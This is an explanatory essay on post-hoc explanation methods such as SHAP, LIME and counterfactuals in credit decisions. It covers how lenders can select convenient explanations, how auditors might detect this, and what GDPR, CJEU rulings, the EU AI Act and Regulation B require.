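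Checking such a claim from outside also takes a lot of data. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who sees only a sample of cases with their decisions and explanations. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other cases from the region it covers. If that region contains one applicant in 10,000, the auditor must collect tens of thousands of records to find even a few. In general, the number of records needed is roughly inversely proportional to the region's share of the population.

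A single explanation can cover a tiny share of the population. In one example that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg analyse, a linear explanation either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the population, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. The example is artificial, and they accept that anchors can be checked on tables with few inputs. Their framework also excludes SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. Even so, they conclude that applicants can never guarantee that a model is trustworthy by pooling their explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

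If the question is whether a model ignores an input, Bhattacharjee and colleagues offer a cheaper safeguard. The organisation shuffles each column of its data separately, so that one person's income may sit beside another's repayment record. It then calculates SHAP values on the shuffled table and averages their sizes. A small average for an input now does imply that removing it would hardly affect the predictions. The proof covers KernelSHAP, the usual software approximation, however well or badly that approximates the true values. (An auditor would still have to check whether other inputs, such as a postcode, stand in for the missing one.)

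Anyone reporting attribution figures should also disclose the choices behind them, since the applicant's −30 for income became −40 with a different reference group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey with a reporting checklist, identifies several such choices, including the reference point and what it means for an input to be "present". Disclosing them makes the figures easier to interpret and reproduce, but doesn't fix an uninformative explanation.

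An auditor who can run the model may not need an explanation. In Yadav and colleagues' simplest test, the auditor submits pairs of cases that differ in only one input and checks whether the decisions differ. If 1% of all possible pairs would get different decisions, about 300 random pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding one. The rule that refuses everyone from the other district would be much easier to catch. If applicants in the first district have the same mix of incomes and records as the original reference group, the rule approves 87.5% of them, so the same share of pairs that differ only in district would get different decisions.

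## Can an outsider trust an explanation written by the organisation under scrutiny?

Real lenders often have a reason to prefer one explanation to another, unlike the lender in these examples. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. In a cooperative setting, such as debugging or scientific research, the people who produce an explanation and those who receive it both want to learn as much as possible about the model. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. A lender that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it benefits most from an explanation that nobody can contest.

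This conflict would matter less if each decision had one correct explanation, because an outsider could then reject any other as false. Bordt and colleagues argue that complex models have no unique "true reason" for a decision. Each method describes a different property of the model, and there is no basis for singling out one of them as the reason. The provider can therefore choose the most convenient explanation without lying.

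The paper shows that providers have this opportunity, but it doesn't establish that they take it, because it doesn't study any real company's explanations. It relies on legal and philosophical argument and small demonstrations on public datasets. The conflict of interest is also only partial, since a lender loses money when it refuses people who would have repaid. But an applicant can't tell which of these interests shaped the explanation.

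### The choices open to the provider

The refused applicant has a low income and a poor repayment record. With all applicants as the reference group, SHAP gives −30 for income and −20 for the record, so income looks like the main reason. Suppose the lender instead compares the applicant with people from the same district, of whom 50% have a high income and 75% have a clean record. The average score is still 20 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.75 × 40 = 70, which is 50 points above the applicant's. But SHAP now gives 40 × (0 − 0.5) = −20 for income and 40 × (0 − 0.75) = −30 for the record, so the record looks like the main reason.

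Changing the reference group can change the main reason given for a refusal, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. The main reason is the applicant's lack of whichever advantage is more common in the group, so a lender can decide which reason to give by choosing the group.

The lender can easily defend comparing an applicant with all applicants, because they face the same rule, or with neighbours, because wages differ between districts. If it would rather not discuss whether its repayment records are accurate, it can use all applicants and put income first in the explanation.

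The lender can also choose a different method:

| The lender's choice | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with all applicants | Income counted most |
| SHAP, compared with the applicant's district | The repayment record counted most |
| LIME | Income and record counted equally |
| Counterfactual that changes income | A high income would have been enough |
| Counterfactual that changes the record | A clean record would have been enough |

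All five statements are true, and they describe a rule simple enough to work out in one's head. More complicated models leave more room for explanations to differ. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's case in a model that predicts income from census data. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to capital gains. They also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a public dataset of loan applicants with 20 inputs.

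Each method also has settings that affect its explanations. LIME's results depend on how many altered copies it makes and how close they stay to the original, and a counterfactual depends on how the software measures distance. Some versions of SHAP replace the reference group with a single reference case. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference case, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions.

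Some choices matter less. *RelShap* (2026) argues that using the training data or the full dataset as the reference makes a negligible difference if the two have similar distributions. The choice matters more when the groups differ, as the applicant's district does from the whole population. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing one input's exact values with ranges. In 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP figures changed a lot but the decision stayed the same. The ranking of the inputs barely changed, however, so an applicant who received only the top reasons would usually have noticed no difference.

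Bordt and colleagues add the model itself to the list of choices. On a dataset of diabetes patients, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient for whom both made the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also finds that models which agree on predictions can disagree on attributions. This seems a weaker objection than the others, because a lender ought to explain the model it uses, and an explanation of a different one would be irrelevant. But a lender might choose between two equally accurate models based on which produces the explanations it would rather give.

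### How often explanations disagree

Early evidence that explanation methods disagree comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. They meant that the methods picked different top inputs, ranked them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the outcome. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees didn't treat different scores as disagreement, since nearly all of them accepted that scores from different methods aren't comparable.

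Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement between six methods. They trained a neural network to predict COMPAS risk groups from seven inputs and compared how each pair of methods ranked those inputs. For ten of the 15 pairs, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has more inputs. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both scored whole regions of the picture.

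They also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Common reasons were that one method had a better theory or was newer, that its result matched intuition, or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses revealed arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure matches the answers of only the 14 people who said they met the problem in their daily work, so it represents 12 people.

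Even so, these habits make it harder to hold providers to account. If honest data scientists pick a favourite method for reasons like these, an outsider can't infer bad faith when a lender does the same.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a credit-risk model. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs overall but disagreed on the order. LIME's top input, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

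Researchers disagree about what it means when explanation methods conflict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only when the methods share settings such as the reference point. Otherwise they calculate different quantities, and agreement would be surprising. This is a good answer for an engineer, who can run both methods and investigate the difference. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. But an applicant usually gets one explanation and doesn't know that another method would have answered a different question. Bordt and colleagues anticipate the objection that their four methods measure different things, and reply that this difference is the point they are making.

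That defence doesn't cover disagreement between two runs of the same method. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case without changing the model, drawing a new reference sample of 100 people each time. They chose 100 because it is widely used in SHAP's official tutorials. On one large credit dataset, with one type of neural network, the input ranked most important differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs.

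The problem was much smaller when the same type of network was used on German Credit and a small diabetes dataset, where the usual leading input came first in about 96–97% of runs. Hwang and colleagues open with a refused German Credit applicant whose top three reasons changed completely between runs, but these figures suggest that this case is unusual. Larger reference samples may help, and for models built from decision trees, software can calculate the values exactly. But a lender using the common settings could rerun the software until it got an answer the lender liked, and each result would be a genuine output of a standard tool.

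### Can an auditor detect selective reporting?

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking for a provider that has a set of candidate counterfactuals and a rule for ranking them, such as "fewest changes first". The provider cherry-picks if it reports an explanation other than the top candidate under its own rule.

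In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Two of the candidate counterfactuals are:

| Candidate | Changes needed | Number of changes | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An income of €28,000, and being a man | 2 | √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.04 |
| B | An income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31 | 3 | √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.02 |

(The distances use incomes and ages rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates, with a change of sex or job type counting as 1.)

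If the lender's rule is to report the explanation with the fewest changes, it must report A and reveal that the model uses the applicant's sex. But it can look at the candidates first, then announce that its rule is to choose the shortest distance, and report B. Both rules are standard, and an auditor who checks B against the announced rule will find nothing wrong.

Using census data, Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect that a provider was avoiding counterfactuals involving sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the model, the code and ten candidate counterfactuals for each person. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, the auditor could see that some reported explanations weren't the closest available. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, the auditor found nothing suspicious in the first ten cases but found eight suspicious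 cases in the first 100.

An auditor with full access and an honest list of candidates is likely to catch the deception by checking enough cases. If 8% of cases reveal it, an auditor who checks ten at random will miss it with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. Checking 36 cases reduces this to about 5%.

The list may not be honest, however, and the auditor may not have this much access. Many counterfactual programs search at random, so their results depend on a starting number called a seed. Hinns and colleagues ran one such program with many seeds, with and without the ban on sensitive inputs, and averaged the results over 500 people. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search produced better counterfactuals, needing fewer changes on average, even though it had fewer inputs to choose from. This happened because the program stops at the first answer it finds. An auditor who sees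 only the quality of the explanations therefore can't reliably tell whether a difference comes from concealment or from the choice of seed.

These experiments used one dataset and mainly one program, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the logical problem with selective reporting is more general. An auditor can rerun the stated procedure and get the same explanation, but can't tell from this how many others the provider produced and discarded. Providers can also manipulate explanations deliberately, but selective reporting requires no tampering with the model or software.

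### Checking the explanation or testing the decisions

An auditor who can't rerun the procedure might compare explanations with other people's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a simple rule *g* that should match the model *f* within some region *R* around the applicant. Its error is the share of other people *x*′ in that region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

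$$L = \Pr\bigl[g(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R\bigr]$$

Suppose the lender says it refuses everyone with both a low income and a poor record. If the two are unrelated, 25% × 50% = 12.5% of applicants fit that description, so an auditor with a file of 1,000 decisions should find about 125 people to check. An explanation that lists many more facts covers far fewer people, so the auditor may have nobody to compare with the applicant.

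Passing the check isn't enough for trust either, because the lender's statement could be accurate even if the lender also refused everyone from the other district. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept this, and call a successful audit of this kind necessary but not sufficient.

An examiner who can run the model on made-up cases is in a much better position. They can submit pairs of cases that differ in only one input, or look for discrimination by comparing approval rates on a dataset of their own choosing. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this access no longer needs the provider's explanations, which they call "useless" in this situation.

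This goes slightly too far. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, explanations saved the auditor many queries, but that auditor received truthful answers, which an examiner can't take for granted here. Bordt and colleagues also accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the examiner designs and runs them.

Full access to the code and training data would help an examiner catch crude tampering. But the examiner still couldn't determine whether to use all applicants or only local ones as the reference group, because neither choice is the correct one.

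### Ways to limit the provider's choice

One response is to fix the explanation method and its settings before anyone applies for a loan. If a regulator required lenders to use SHAP with all of the previous year's applicants as the reference group, a lender could not switch to a group from the applicant's district after seeing the result. Hinns and colleagues recommend shared standards for fields such as banking, covering the type of model, the explanation method and the ranking rule. They also want providers to declare their random seeds in advance or combine results from several seeds. A standard can't make its reference group the only correct one, but it stops the organisation under scrutiny from choosing the group that favours it.

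Hwang and colleagues propose that organisations report how much explanations vary across runs. Computing time is a poor excuse for not doing so, at least for individual refusals. Their calculation for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person, so five runs for one person would take less than a minute.

Law can also narrow the choice without naming an algorithm. Regulation B is an American rule on credit decisions. Under the Federal Reserve's official commentary on it, a lender that automatically refuses people because of, say, a past bankruptcy must disclose that specific factor. If an applicant passes an automated score but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons given must relate to what the employee reviewed. These requirements tie the explanation to the step that caused the refusal, but they don't settle how to rank the inputs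 within a complex score.

Another option is to have someone else calculate the explanation. An ombudsman with access to the lender's model could choose its own reference group, or calculate results for several groups, and give the results to the applicant. The lender would then no longer control the method, settings or selection. This requires the same access as testing the decisions directly, so it makes most sense when an applicant needs an account of one case and the ombudsman can also run those tests.

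Penalties could deter lenders from inventing explanations or departing from a declared procedure. Bordt and colleagues observe that a provider has a reason to be truthful when it will deal again with people who can test its explanations. A lender may never see a refused applicant again, but it will keep dealing with its regulator, so a regulator's penalties should influence it more than an applicant's distrust. But a penalty for false statements would not apply to a lender that chose the more convenient reference group, because −30 for income and −20 for the record are correct figures. To punish that choice, the regulator would need a rule that specifies which group to use or forbids explanations that are true but misleading.

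## What must people affected by a decision be told, and do these tools tell them?

European and American law both entitle a refused loan applicant to some account of the refusal, but neither requires the lender to use SHAP, LIME or any other particular method. The main European rules require an explanation the applicant can understand and use to challenge the decision, while the American rule requires the principal reasons for it. A lender can use a post-hoc method to prepare either, but the method's output usually covers only part of what the law requires.

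### The company that owes the explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right of access to the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), this includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. People have a right to this information at least for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

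These rights would be worth little if the company that calculates a score could say that somebody else makes the decision. After a lender refused a loan to a woman the court papers call OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

If that were right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed one, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. However, the CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a determining role in granting credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The ruling depends on that finding, so it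 may not apply to an agency whose score is only one of several things a loan officer considers.

### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her contradicted the assessment by suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

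In October 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The decision became final, but the company gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, concluded that the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert said this included the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert said the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the information.

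The CJEU did not adopt this list. It ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The organisation must explain even a complicated system, and must do so well enough for the person to contest the decision.

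The words "actually applied" matter most for post-hoc methods. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain the difference. A LIME explanation could fail for a similar reason if LIME's simple model misrepresents how the real model treated the person. The court did not specify how close an approximation must be, so it is unclear whether an estimated SHAP value would be good enough.

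A different part of Article 15 entitles people to see the data itself and check that it is correct. For an applicant whose lender has wrongly recorded a missed payment, this may be more useful than any explanation of the score.

Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrecy. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data when that access would compromise a company's secrets. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

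An authority that receives the protected information may be able to test an explanation that the applicant has to take on trust. The staff of these authorities have a duty of secrecy, which weakens the case for withholding the material from them. However, they may lack the time or skill to test a credit model. The process can also be slow. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the first court's decision and the CJEU's ruling, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

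### Newer European rules on credit and AI

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made solely by automated means, so whether they apply can be disputed whenever an employee is involved. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers more cases because it applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The consumer can then ask the creditor for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation and a review of the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

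EU countries have had to apply these rules since 20 November 2026. Because the rules come from a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it. The directive does not define "logic" or "effects" further. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that an explanation could in principle range from a note that AI was involved to a set of formulas. Lenders can take some guidance from the CJEU's reading of similar words in the GDPR, since the judges in CK's case would have accepted neither extreme.

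The EU's AI Act adds two duties that are easy to confuse. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions for using it. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises these instructions as covering the system's capabilities and limits and how to interpret its output. A bank that buys a scoring system receives the instructions, but its customers get nothing directly from this duty.

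Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 86 applies even when the decision is not fully automated. SHAP and LIME do not examine the system's role in the procedure, because attributing a score to its inputs doesn't show whether an employee could have overruled it.

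An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed obligations for many high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include Article 13, so the duty to deployers has not yet started.

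Article 86 is in a later chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, another law firm's guide, notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed, so on its wording Article 86 already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the articles that lawmakers postponed include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system formally has that status until December 2027.

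Lenders can also argue that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. Górski reaches this conclusion because Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right elsewhere. But the words "to the extent" suggest a narrower exclusion, under which Article 86 would still apply where the directive leaves gaps. For instance, an applicant might rely on Article 86 if a lender explained the score clearly but not what part it had played in the final decision.

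### American reasons for refusing credit

American law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before SHAP existed. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons stated must be the principal ones, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

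The official commentary on Regulation B allows various methods of choosing these reasons and describes two. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed.

In the lending example, the refused applicant got no points for income or repayment record. The average across all applicants is 30 points for income and 20 for the record, so the shortfalls are 30 and 20, which are the SHAP figures with the signs reversed. Applicants who only just passed have either a high income or a clean record, but not both. If income and record are unrelated, 75% of these people have the high income and 25% have the clean record, so they average 30 points for income and 10 for the record. Income is the larger shortfall whether the refused applicant is compared with all applicants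 or only with those who just passed.

SHAP therefore suits this duty better than it suits the European ones. The commentary also restricts the lender's choice of reference group, because any other method must give results substantially similar to one of the two it describes. A lender would find it hard to defend comparing the applicant only with people from the same district, which would put the repayment record first. But the commentary assumes a scorecard that gives points for each factor separately. A model whose inputs interact has no such points, so the lender has to choose a method for working out each factor's share.

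The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that listed "income" and "repayment record" could be acceptable even if it left out that improving either one would have been enough for approval.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, issued two circulars on how they apply to complex models. In the first, in 2022, it stated that creditors could not use a model that prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so creditors relying on them must be able to check that the explanations are accurate. In the second, in 2023, it warned creditors against picking the nearest reason from a standard checklist when the real one was more specific.

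The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. This removed its published guidance on post-hoc explanations but left Regulation B in place, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of the regulation, mainly those on discrimination, but did not propose removing this duty.

Colorado approved a broader duty in 2024. Under SB 24-205, an organisation that used a high-risk system to make an adverse decision about someone's job, housing, loan or other important matter would have had to state the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed and what kinds of data it had used. The state postponed that law before it took effect. A newer one, SB 26-189, is due to start in January 2027.

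| Rule | Who owes what to whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for the automated decision must explain the procedure and principles it applied to the person's data | On request, for decisions made solely by automated means with significant effects |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The creditor must give the consumer a clear explanation and human intervention | On request, when assessing the consumer involves automated processing of personal data |
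| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider must give the deployer instructions, including how to interpret the output | For high-risk systems, from December 2027 in the case of credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the affected person | For decisions with significant effects that use certain high-risk systems |
| Regulation B | The creditor must give the applicant specific principal reasons | When the creditor refuses credit or takes other adverse action |

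### The case for counterfactuals

The CJEU suggested that the Austrian court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is the closest the CJEU came to endorsing a type of explanation. The suggestion closely resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, though the judges did not use that term.

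One good reason for the suggestion is that the refused applicant can understand "you would have been approved with a high income" without knowing what a Shapley value is. The statement is also about this decision, and the lender can make it without disclosing the formula. If the lender adds that a clean record would also have been enough, the applicant knows nearly everything about a rule that uses only those two facts.

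The Court's wording is also broader than the usual counterfactual, because it covers changes that would have made no difference. If the lender confirms that living in the other district would not have changed the result, an applicant who suspects discrimination by address learns something that the other two statements don't show. Most counterfactual software doesn't report such facts, because it searches for changes that reverse the decision.

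However, the judgment does not establish that a counterfactual alone is enough. The Court made a suggestion for this kind of profiling and left the decision to the Austrian judges. It also required that people be able to understand which of their data the company had used, and a counterfactual includes only the data it changes. A lender with 20 facts on file might report a change to one and leave out the other 19. The lender could fill that gap with a list of the data used, which requires no explanation method.

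The lender also chooses which counterfactual to send, and even one chosen honestly may not help the applicant challenge the decision. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have been enough can plan for the next application, but does not yet have an argument that the threshold was unreasonable.

### How legal experts judged the tools

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of whether lawyers find these methods adequate. The researchers showed the methods' output to specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. They contacted about thirty experts, got nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. Participants answered the questionnaire as if they were an imaginary bank's own legal adviser. The bank used a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict which customers were a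 high credit risk.

Everyone saw global SHAP, a chart of each input's average importance across all customers. Each person also saw two of three local explanations of a refusal: SHAP values, a table of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and the output of LORE, which gives one rule for the actual decision and another for the opposite one.

| Explanation | People who judged it | Could the customer use it to contest the decision? | Could the customer use it to check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
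|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly not |
| Counterfactuals from DiCE | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules from LORE | 4 | Divided between no and undecided | Divided |

Global SHAP did worst, largely because it contained nothing about the customer. One expert could not see how to build a coherent argument from it. Some participants found local SHAP more useful, but the charts confused others, and several would have preferred plain text. In the interviews, one of the experts complained that the explanations were hard to follow "even [for] me, who has read a paper or two".

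Counterfactuals were narrowly the best at helping people contest a decision, but most participants thought an average consumer would find them unclear. One participant wrote that they seemed "great to make a customer happy" because they showed how to improve the next application, but could not imagine using them to assess the risk of discrimination.

The model classified the bank's customer as high-risk correctly in one version of the case and wrongly in the other. The experts' answers did not differ noticeably between the two versions, so State and colleagues combined them. Several experts said they needed to know how the model worked whatever the outcome. That is a reasonable legal position, but someone who has been wrongly refused more urgently needs to find out that the prediction was wrong, which none of the explanations was designed to show.

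The sample was tiny, and the majority in favour of counterfactuals came from six people who each answered twice. Participants also judged what a customer could do with the explanations without seeing any customers use them. One participant called the explanations a good intermediate stage before a final product, so clearer wording might have improved the results. But the study also favoured the tools in some ways. The bank in the scenario gave its explanations voluntarily and did not manipulate them, and the judges were experts, although the explanations were meant for an ordinary customer.

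Asking the experts to advise the bank may also have affected their answers on whether the bank and its customers had a conflict of interest over these explanations. In the questionnaires, the experts saw no conflict. In the interviews, where they could speak for themselves, some still saw none, but one saw "conflicts in many dimensions".

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of SHAP. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, then decided which of these properties each article of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, they required an explanation that leaves out irrelevant inputs, includes the relevant ones, stays stable and is short. They gave half weight to resistance against manipulation. A method's score on each group of properties is a weighted average:

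$$w = \frac{\sum_s \lambda_s \,\text{score}(s)}{\sum_s \lambda_s}$$

Here *s* is a property, its score is its rating divided by 5, and λ is its legal weight, which is 1 for a full requirement and 0.5 for a partial one. For example, DiCE got 1 out of 5 for stability and 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation, so its robustness is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4. The overall score is the average of the three group scores.

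| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranked first of the ten methods. The ranking depends heavily on ratings that ChatGPT first estimated and the researchers then revised, every one, after reviewing the literature. Most of DiCE's shortfall came from its low stability rating, given because its answers can change from run to run. If a lender fixed the program's settings in advance and this raised its stability rating from 1 to 4, DiCE's overall score would also be 0.80.

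SHAP's ratings look generous. It got full marks for including every relevant input and 4 out of 5 for stability, despite the counterexample Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed and the changes between runs that Hwang and colleagues found. Sovrano and colleagues found that small changes to the legal weights would not affect the rankings, but they did not report the same test for the ratings.

The formula's bigger limitation is that it doesn't measure whether recipients understand the explanation or can use it. Sovrano and colleagues deliberately left presentation aside, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. Their framework can help an engineer choose which method to develop further, but it can't establish that a SHAP chart explains "the main elements of the decision" to a refused applicant. The lawyers in the other study mostly thought that such charts explained too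 little.

An earlier legal analysis, *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), was less optimistic about the technology. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared the demands of data protection, product safety, liability and company law. They concluded that each area calls for different properties and that existing methods fully satisfy none of them. The main weaknesses were that explanations may be incorrect and do not indicate how confident a reader should be in them.

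### Experiments with the people on the receiving end

Lawyers can judge what a customer ought to be able to do, but finding out what customers actually do requires experiments. These are scarce, even for counterfactual explanations, the type that seems most suitable for the public. A 2021 survey cited by State and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 21% of counterfactual methods on people.

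Existing experiments often measure whether people feel fairly treated. In *It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues showed people imaginary decisions about loans, car insurance and other matters, with four styles of explanation. One style listed how much each input had counted, and another described what changes would have altered the result. The style affected how just the decisions seemed only when people could compare several styles. When each person saw one style throughout, the differences between the cases hid any effect. Seeing one style is closer to real life, because an applicant normally gets whatever explanation the lender has chosen.

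In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 participants to consider loan decisions that came with or without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made them think the procedure was fairer. The researchers found no such effect for human oversight.

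This fits the idea of accountability as a relation, in which informing someone is only the first step. It also suggests that a lender can't make up for a missing complaints procedure by sending better charts. But the participants were judging imaginary loans, and they may have felt better informed than they were. A stronger experiment would give people a decision containing a real error and count how many found it and got it corrected. Feature attributions might do badly on such a test, because they take the recorded data as given.

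### Should organisations justify decisions instead?

Górski argues that technical explanations fail consumers because they were made to meet developers' needs, not just because their charts are bad. They describe how a model reached its output, but a consumer needs to know whether the decision was right and what to do about it. A lender that gives a consumer the developer's explanation may create what Górski calls "regulatory fiction", in which the lender formally complies with a transparency rule but the consumer gains nothing.

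The argument relies on an old philosophical distinction between how a scientist came to think of a theory (the context of discovery) and the evidence that supports it (the context of justification). Similarly, a judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that led to the ruling. A Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should not be able to justify its decision just by citing the score.

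In the lending example, a technical explanation gives −30 for income and −20 for the repayment record. In a justification, the lender might say that the applicant's file shows a missed payment in March, that its policy requires either a clean record or a high income, and that past borrowers with neither defaulted too often. The applicant can challenge each part without understanding the model. The missed payment may have been recorded by mistake, the policy may break discrimination law, or the figures on past borrowers may be out of date.

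The existing rules partly support this view. European data protection authorities recommend telling people which categories of data the organisation used and why it considers each one relevant. Górski treats these elements as necessary, though State and colleagues describe the same list as suggestions for good practice. In CK's case, the CJEU ruled that providing a formula does not satisfy the law. But the judges required Dun & Bradstreet only to explain what it had done with CK's data, not to defend its choice of criteria. Górski is proposing a broader reading of the right than any judgment discussed here has adopted.

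Górski also somewhat overstates the case against technical explanations. If a lender's model has learned to penalise people from one district, someone has to discover this before anyone can ask the lender to justify it. A counterfactual or an attribution may expose the rule. Developers and auditors would still need such tools even if customers never saw their output.

Relying on justifications is dangerous mainly because a lender can write a persuasive one that has little to do with how the model reached its decision. It could cite the missed payment when the model refused the loan because of the applicant's district. Judges' reasons carry some weight partly because a higher court can review them, but most refused applicants have no equivalent review. Górski suggests that language models could eventually draft justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation methods,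 but accepts that these drafts might contain convincing falsehoods. Applicants would find a false reason even harder to spot in fluent prose than in a chart.

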